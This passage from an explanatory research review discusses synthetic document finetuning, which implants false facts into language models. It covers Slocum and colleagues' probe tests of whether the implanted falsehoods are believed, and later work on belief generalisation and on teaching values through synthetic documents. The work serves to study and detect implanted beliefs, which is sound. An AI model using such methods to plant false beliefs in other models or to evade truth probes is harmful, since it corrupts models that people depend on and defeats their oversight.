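$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Slocum and colleagues fitted the probe's parameters, w and b, on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied the probe to the implanted facts. They count a fact as believed only if the probe classifies the implanted false statement as true and the original true statement as false.

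Both SDF and prompting passed this test for most facts other than the egregious ones. This makes the probe weak evidence of belief, since the prompted models abandoned the same facts as soon as someone challenged them. Familiarity from repeated training can't explain why the prompted models passed, because prompting involves no training. The probe may detect which answer the model predicts in the current context, which a persuasive prompt can change just as training does.

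In a stricter experiment, the researchers tried to tell implanted falsehoods apart from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics that they had left alone. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all those about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events.

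The later events are weaker evidence that SDF can make a falsehood look like ordinary knowledge, because the model had never learned what really happened and so had no contrary knowledge for a probe to detect. The earlier events are better evidence, but there are only three of them.

Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that detection doesn't prove disbelief either. They found that the probe responded to features for how normal a statement seemed and for hypothetical situations. The synthetic documents also contain more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do. The probe may therefore have responded to the style of the training texts, although the researchers had implanted true facts to control for this.

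### Did the training documents already contain the answers?

SDF may do well on distant questions because some of its 40,000 documents already cover them. The descriptions deliberately include implications of the fact, and a document about running a bakery could easily mention that hot ovens wear out quickly. The model would then only need to recall the consequence, not work it out.

Slocum and colleagues varied the number of different prompts used to write the documents while keeping the total at 40,000. With the least variety, the model trained only on paraphrases of the description. More variety made little difference to direct questions but greatly improved the generality scores. They conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the fact with what it knows. But varied documents also mention more consequences of the fact, so the model could also have learned those consequences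 directly from the text. A better test would remove every document that mentions oven wear and then ask the model about maintenance.

Some results are hard to explain by coverage alone. The models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, even though all the documents were in English. They also used the facts when planning tasks and writing code, although these tasks look very different from the training text.

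AlphaEdit's failure is inconclusive, since the comparison varied more than the amount of text. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each claim brought no consistent improvement. Its format is also unsuited to these facts, because a narrow vote on an amendment is hard to reduce to a compact subject and object. The experiment shows that AlphaEdit can't insert a complicated story, but it is weaker evidence about simple facts like those in COUNTERFACT.

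### Later tests of implanted beliefs

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to test whether a model accepts the consequences of a fact taught through SDF. A model trained on the claim that astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025, for example, should assign a higher probability to publishers updating astronomy textbooks in 2026. A model with 3 billion parameters shifted its related beliefs in the expected direction, but it also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model kept its control beliefs more stable but did not always change the related ones by much. The older benchmarks showed the same conflict between spreading an edit to related facts and keeping it from affecting unrelated ones.

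*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) studies both SDF and training on politically slanted conversations. It reports that the effect of the political training weakened as questions moved further from the training topics, but still influenced a later task that tested for gender bias.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which repeats some earlier SDF experiments, considers measurement the main problem. It argues that language models have a collection of tendencies that resemble belief, rather than crisp beliefs that a tester can check. The model that used the inverse cube law in one setting and rejected it in another fits this description well. For such a model, scoring each kind of behaviour separately is more useful than judging whether it believes the law.

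Researchers have also begun to use synthetic documents to teach values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their specification, which sets out how a model should behave, before the usual training in good behaviour. Two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. The documents had therefore changed what the models learned from later examples, which no test of recall would detect.
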